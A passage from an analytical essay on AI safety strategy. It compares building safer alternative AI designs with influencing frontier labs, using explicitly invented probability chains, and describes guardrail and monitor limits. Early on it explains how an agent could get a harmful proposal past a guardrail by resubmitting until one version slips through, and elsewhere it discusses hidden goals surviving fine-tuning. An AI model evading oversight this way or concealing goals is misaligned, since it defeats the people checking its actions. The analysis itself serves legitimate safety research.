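Between these extremes, an auditor can sometimes rely on samples. If 5% of the factual claims in a long report are false, an auditor who checks 20 claims at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sampling works here because a report contains many similar claims, but it can't be used to judge a ten-year contract, which has only one outcome.

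A weaker guardrail is therefore most useful where damage is easy to recognise or the agent can attach evidence that is easy to check. Developers can create more of these cases by requiring a proof with any change to critical software, or a reversible trial before a permanent decision. The hospital group, for example, might close one warehouse for three months and keep the lease. The delay is part of the alignment tax, but it lets the guardrail observe effects that it can't predict.

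An agent could also get a harmful proposal past a guardrail by trying repeatedly. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals, and the agent submits a new version after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With a limit of three attempts, it is about 3%. An agent that could predict the guardrail's mistakes would need fewer attempts, so a sensible developer would send the task to a person after a few refusals.

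The summer's attack on Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence about defending with a weaker model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models, but Hugging Face found it worth running in an emergency. The agents still got in, and a critic quoted in the article says that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

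A guardrail therefore doesn't need to match the frontier, but it must keep improving, or the share of proposals it can't judge will grow as agents become more capable.

### How far behind a three-year project would finish

Few outside groups can train a large model, so many start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the true lag may be longer than four months.

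Estimates for hacking skills are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, while earlier models trailed by six to ten. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

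A simple formula shows what this means for a builder:

gap at release = r × (L + D) / 12 + t

- r is the number of points the frontier gains each year.
- L is the open-weight lag in months.
- D is the number of months between choosing a base model and releasing the finished system.
- t is the alignment tax, in points.

The table sets L to seven months and t to 3 points, an invented value. It uses Epoch's rate of 14 points a year and double that rate, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before.

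| Builder's plan | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same base model for all three years | 53 | 103 |
| Develop the method for three years, then spend six months applying it to the newest open model | 18 | 33 |
| The same, but apply it in one month | 12 | 22 |

On Epoch AI's scores, Meta's LLaMA-65B (released in February 2023) is about 53 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and hardly anyone would choose the older model for serious work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) is roughly 18 points behind Fable 5, and GPT-5 is roughly 12 points behind it.

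How long the research takes therefore matters less than how quickly the builder can apply the result to a new model. A three-year project that ends with a recipe and good software can finish about a year behind the frontier at the slower rate, while one that ends with a single trained model finishes nearly four years behind. The calculation assumes that the recipe still works on models developed after it, which is a strong assumption for a safety method.

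The three designs differ in how easily they could keep up with the frontier. Conjecture wrote programs around other companies' models and could replace a model when a better one appeared. ARIA's proof checker can check a proof from any model, and ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work because it expected the labs to supply the missing skills. LawZero has the most difficulty because its full design begins with a random network, so each update needs a new training run. The lag depends on how much computing power LawZero can afford.

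Index points are also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because a system 18 points behind may already do a particular job well enough. A clinic that wants to summarise appointment letters gains little from a model that can also do research mathematics. The gap matters most for new and difficult work, where a guardrail would have to assess the strongest agents.

### Building on someone else's model

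Starting from an open-weight model narrows the gap with the frontier but may bring in the flaws a builder set out to avoid. Developers also train these models to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning, the two steps that Bengio blames for unwanted goals. If LawZero fine-tuned such a model into a predictor, it would have to remove whatever goals the model already had, much as the labs try to do now.

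Thomson Reuters argues that many institutions can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. In its own project, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, the team looked for patterns of activity inside the open model that accompanied unwanted behaviour, and adjusted the weights to weaken those patterns while preserving the model's useful abilities. It then trained the model to favour responses that followed a published set of principles. These methods may work well on faults that researchers know how to look for, but a goal that affected the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances could survive them.

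LawZero could also depend on an existing language model for its data, because such a model is the obvious tool for sorting the training text into observations and claims. If that model tended to treat a certain kind of claim as fact, the predictor would learn the error from thousands of records. Bengio and colleagues require most sources to be labelled as claims by default, which makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

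A second safeguard is less useful if it shares the first one's flaws. Suppose a lab's own monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If an outside guardrail also missed 10%, independently, only 1% would get past both. But if the two were built from similar models, the guardrail might still miss 10% when tested alone yet miss 60% of the actions that the monitor missed, so 6% would get past both.

Something similar applies to funding research programmes. Two projects that each have a 20% chance of success, for unrelated reasons, give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If both depend on removing hidden goals from the same family of open models, they may well succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success could be little better than 20%. A funder who wants several independent attempts should ask which models each project starts from, as well as how different the theories sound.

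Builders also depend on developers continuing to publish their weights. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which is awkward for a Canadian and German project meant partly to reduce reliance on other countries. Unlike a rented model, a downloaded one can't be withdrawn, as the American government did with Anthropic's best models in June. But if open releases stopped, the seven-month lag in the calculation would grow by a month every month.

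Relying on a frontier model does the least harm when something independent checks its work. If Claude had hidden goals, it still couldn't get an invalid proof past ARIA's checker, although those goals could influence a specification it helped to write. Scientist AI has no such checker for most of its answers, so the origin of its predictor matters more. For LawZero, training from scratch also makes the results easier to interpret. If a predictor adapted from an open model deceived its users, researchers would struggle to tell whether LawZero's method had failed or the original model's goals had survived it.

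## How much each route can change

A safer design reduces risk only if it works, arrives in time and reaches the systems that matter. Influencing frontier labs has its own conditions for success. One way to compare the two routes is to list the conditions for each, assign a rough probability to each condition given the earlier ones, and multiply.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith broke the question into a series of claims, the first being that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. Anyone estimating the probability of each step in such a chain has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For instance, a builder whose design has been shown to work will find customers more easily than a typical builder. Estimates that ignore this will be too low, and multiplying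 them together may make every option look not worth trying.

### Two chains with invented numbers

The chains are as follows.

- Building: chance the design works × chance it is ready in time × chance that developers adopt it or a law requires it × share of total risk it covers × cut in that risk
- Influence: chance the lab or government agrees × chance the change survives competition × share of total risk it covers × cut in that risk

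All the values in the table are invented. The last column shows how much each value would have to change, with the others fixed, for the two routes to tie.

| Route | Condition | Value | Value for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The design works | 20% | 37.5% |
| Building | It is ready in time | 40% | 75% |
| Building | Developers adopt it | 25% | 47% |
| Building | Share of total risk covered | 50% | 94% |
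| Building | Cut in that risk | 80% | Impossible |
| Influence | The lab or government agrees | 50% | 27% |
| Influence | The change survives competition | 50% | 27% |
| Influence | Share of total risk covered | 60% | 32% |
| Influence | Cut in that risk | 10% | 5.3% |

Building removes 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8% of the total risk on average, and influence removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.5%. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 10%. If that is right, building would lower the risk to 9.92% and influence to 9.85%. These changes are small, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, either one would save millions of lives on average.

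The comparison so far ignores cost. If building cost $200 million and influence $20 million, each dollar spent on influence would remove about 19 times as much risk as a dollar spent on building. But the labs admit only a few evaluators and the number of legislators to brief is limited, so this ratio doesn't justify moving the other $180 million to influence.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

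One good experimental result could put building ahead of influencing labs. Suppose a design that works would pass LawZero's small-model comparison 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 30% of the time. A pass would raise the chance that the design works from 20% to 43%, above the 37.5% at which the two routes tie. A fail would lower it to about 3%. The comparison is worth running early, whichever route a funder currently prefers.

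A drop in a model's scores on standard tests after LawZero's training might have nothing to do with LawZero's method. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that most of the open-weight models LawZero had tried lost points on these tests after a little fine-tuning of any kind, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests.

The 10% cut is the weakest number on the influence side. Apollo and OpenAI reduced covert actions about thirtyfold in tests, but nobody knows how much of that reduction carries over to a model that is trying to hide something. The number also covers only the changes that labs accept, which may be the least important ones. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that labs select strongly against research that doesn't serve their own goals.

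Suppose half of outsiders' proposals would cut risk by 1% and labs accept 90% of them, while the other half would cut it by 19% and labs accept 10%. Labs would still accept half of all proposals, and the average proposal would still offer a 10% cut. But the average accepted proposal would cut risk by only 2.8%. The influence route would then remove 0.4% of the total risk, half as much as the building route.

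ARIA's gatekeeper plan ran into problems with time and agreement, although nobody had shown that the design was unworkable. ARIA now lists among its open problems that a proof is useful only to the extent that the parties involved are willing to act on it.

### Shorter timelines, longer timelines and compulsory adoption

The next table changes the starting values to fit four different situations.

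| Situation | Building removes | Influence removes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Short timelines: 10% chance the design is ready in time | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Long timelines: 80% chance the design is ready, 30% chance the lab's change lasts | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| A law that only the new design can satisfy: 90% chance of adoption | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| A law requiring today's best practice: 90% chance each of agreement and survival | 0.8% | 4.9% |

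Short timelines hurt builders most, but they also hurt campaigners. If the chance of passing a law in time fell from 50% to 20%, the influence route through governments would remove only 0.6%. Short timelines least affect a method that a lab can add to its next training run.

Builders can partly protect themselves against running out of time by releasing something early. Bengio wants a plan that gives an "anytime answer", so that LawZero has something useful to offer whenever time runs out. It might soon make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, though the guardrail would lack the mathematical guarantees. Bengio thinks the full agent could take years.

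More time helps a group building an alternative system finish it, but also gives competitors more chances to undo what a lab has agreed to. A promise that lasts one year is worth a lot if the danger comes next year and much less if it comes in ten.

A compulsory rule can favour either route, depending on what it requires. Building would achieve more than influence if the rule set a standard that only the new design could meet, but influence would gain more if the rule required every lab to do what the most careful one already does. Builders can't count on the first kind of rule, however. At the starting values, it would need about a one-in-three chance of passing for building to match influence.

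### How each route changes the other's chances

So far the chains have been separate, but success on one route can improve the other's chances. Bengio argues in the interview that governments are unwilling to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe and capable system would remove much of that fear. Suppose a law requiring the new design has a 10% chance of passing if governments are unaware of the design, and a 40% chance once they have seen it work. Building would remove about 1.0% of the risk in the first case and 1.6% in the second, which is more than influence would remove. Campaigners would deserve as much credit as builders for the extra 0.6 points, since neither could have produced them alone.

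Pressure on frontier labs can also help those building alternative systems. Bengio expects public concern to push labs to fund safer designs, and legal liability could make those designs profitable. Campaigners can also give builders more time. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at today's pace, instead of letting it accelerate as the companies intend, could be a win. That would give LawZero a better chance of finishing its work before dangerous systems arrive.

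A failure can do damage beyond its own project. If LawZero spent hundreds of millions of dollars and its design didn't work, labs could tell legislators that the best-known attempt at an alternative had failed. Suppose this lowered the chance of agreement on the influence route from 50% to 40%. Influence would then remove 1.2% of the risk instead of 1.5%. Since the design has an 80% chance of failing, the expected loss is 0.24 percentage points, nearly a third of the expected gain from building. There is little evidence that this happens. Conjecture's closure doesn't seem to have hurt ControlAI's campaign, though probably few legislators had heard of Conjecture. A failed law could do similar harm if it was expensive to follow and prevented nothing.

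The routes are also partly substitutes. Rob Wiblin told Bengio in April 2026 that most people entering technical safety work choose to improve the labs' current methods. They reason that fixing the worst mistakes could cut the risk of disaster from perhaps 50% to 10%, and that a much better design that then took the risk to zero would reduce it by only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that people should try both, because a new design would cost a fraction of what the companies spend.

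Wiblin's comparison assumes that the fixes succeed. If they had a 60% chance of success and otherwise did nothing, they would remove 24 percentage points of risk on average (0.6 × 40). A perfect alternative that everyone used would remove 10 points if the fixes had worked and 50 if they hadn't, for an average of 26. An alternative is therefore most valuable if current methods fail. But with the starting values, the chance that it works, arrives in time and wins adoption is 2%, which reduces the 26 points to about half a point.

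### Harm from building

A better design might also make AI more capable. Bengio expects Scientist AI to reason better than ordinary models because its training forces it to break arguments into checkable parts. He also expects it to cope better with unfamiliar situations because it looks for causes. These advantages would make labs more likely to adopt the design, but a lab could copy the reasoning method and keep training its agents with rewards. If there were a 20% chance of this, and it raised the total risk by 5%, the expected harm would be 1%, more than the 0.8% that building removes in the example. The evidence for both the benefit and the harm is still theoretical.

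There is much better evidence that a careful builder can turn into another competitor, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

A design that worked as promised could still be misused. Bengio now suspects that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is even more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent accidental loss of control. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would be very useful to a dictator. Someone could also deliberately remove the guardrail.

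### Harm from influence

An undated forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that good safety research can make a catastrophe more likely ("P(doom)" is slang for its probability). Without regulation, careful labs that adopt the research slow down and fall behind reckless labs that ignore it. Investors then back the leaders, whose models help them improve even faster.

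A safety method could raise the overall risk of disaster if it delays the lab that adopts it. Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab are equally likely to build the most powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 4% if the careful lab wins and 12% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 8%. A new safety method cuts the careful lab's risk by a fifth, to 3.2%, but the delay it causes lowers that lab's chance of winning to 40%. The overall risk rises to about 8.5%. The method increases overall risk if it lowers the careful lab's chance of winning by more than about 4.5 percentage points.

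According to the post, the argument's weakest premise is perhaps that safety slows a lab down. Some safety work makes testing cheaper, and a reckless lab might lose time after an accident. The argument also doesn't apply to a fix with almost no alignment tax, such as the change to training instructions that Anthropic adopted. It is a good reason to prefer methods with a low tax and, when the tax is high, to seek laws that bind every lab.

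Outsiders who work with a lab can also end up winning small changes in exchange for their silence. The dismissals at OpenAI are some evidence of pressure, as is METR's admission about its relationships with the companies, but METR has also published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. The claim that cooperation shields labs from scrutiny has less support. Bengio's complaint that lab leaders have often spoken about the risks while safety research has lost priority fits the claim, but nobody appears to have measured whether having outside evaluators makes legislators or customers less cautious.

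Campaigns can also backfire. Warnings that AI would be enormously powerful have sometimes encouraged people to build it. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, believes this has already increased the risk. He thinks campaigners can avoid the mistake by stressing AI's danger instead of its importance. His research found that peaceful protests usually increase public support, though he admits that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, for reasons he doesn't understand.

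### Published attempts to rank the strategies

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (December 2024) surveyed 76 experts, from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and biological and nuclear risk, on 27 ways to reduce risks from general-purpose AI. Three measures did best: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these were effective in all four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combinations.

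Evaluators and legislators already ask labs for all three, so the survey gives some support to the influence route. But the experts judged only what would work if developers did it. An outside researcher also needs to know how likely she is to get developers to do it.

In a review written before the 2026 congressional elections, Dickens prioritizes policy advocacy over both technical and policy research, mainly because advocacy is more neglected. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the review, putting safety ideas into practice receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate that AI governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one. He adds that research suits a world that can spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus, and he doubts that we have that long.

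He acknowledges the limits of his ranking. He spent three months on the whole review and only an hour on some topics, has no background in policy, and made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to each kind of work. He also excluded technical projects early on because other funders were already looking for them. The review is therefore a better argument for funding more advocates than for closing LawZero.

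Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranges strategies by how much political will exists.

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives the world about ten years for safety work.
- In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years.
- In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company has little support and limited computing power.

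A three-year building project would easily finish in time under Plan A, and perhaps under Plan B. It would finish too late under Plan C or D, where outsiders could do more by giving that small team methods that are ready to use and need few resources. Builders and their critics therefore disagree partly about which of these scenarios to expect.

Writers disagree even more about whether safety researchers should work for the labs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* concludes that "it's complicated". It says that a job at a lab may be the best option for some people, but that some jobs could be extremely harmful, and that money and social ties can cloud a person's judgement. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* objects to treating this as an individual choice. It argues that if careers organisations stopped recommending the labs and said openly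 that the labs had broken their side of the bargain, a whole community might start trying to restrict the labs' work. One person's refusal would achieve little of this, so estimating the impact of each job separately will miss the effect of many people refusing together.

### Crediting a change to one cause

Filling in the chains with real numbers would require knowing how often outsiders have changed what labs do, which the record seldom shows. For example, two news reports on 9 September 2026 explained the labs' recent pauses differently. Fortune attributed steps by OpenAI and Anthropic partly to concern among researchers and the July letter from lab employees. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its development. It also quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had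 solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

All of these explanations may be true. One way to assign credit is to ask whether OpenAI would have paused without a given cause. If the pause required both the letter and the attack, each gets full credit, for a total of 200%. If either would have been enough, neither gets any. An outsider who only makes a decision happen sooner deserves credit only for the time gained.

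Outside groups often report their contact with labs. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, says in its 2025 annual report that it received a growing number of requests for advice from governments and from AI companies writing safety policies. Former participants in its programmes went on to Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Outside research can therefore reach decision-makers through advice and through people, but the report doesn't show what the companies would have written without the advice.

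Specific changes are easier to trace to their source than general ones, because a decision to slow down could have many causes, but few people would independently propose the same unusual sentence in a training instruction. Published responses also make changes easier to trace. When OpenAI listed which of its reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss it had accepted and rejected, outsiders could at least see where the changes had come from. If labs did this for every outside review, researchers could begin to replace the invented 50% with a measured rate and check whether the accepted proposals were the ones that mattered least.
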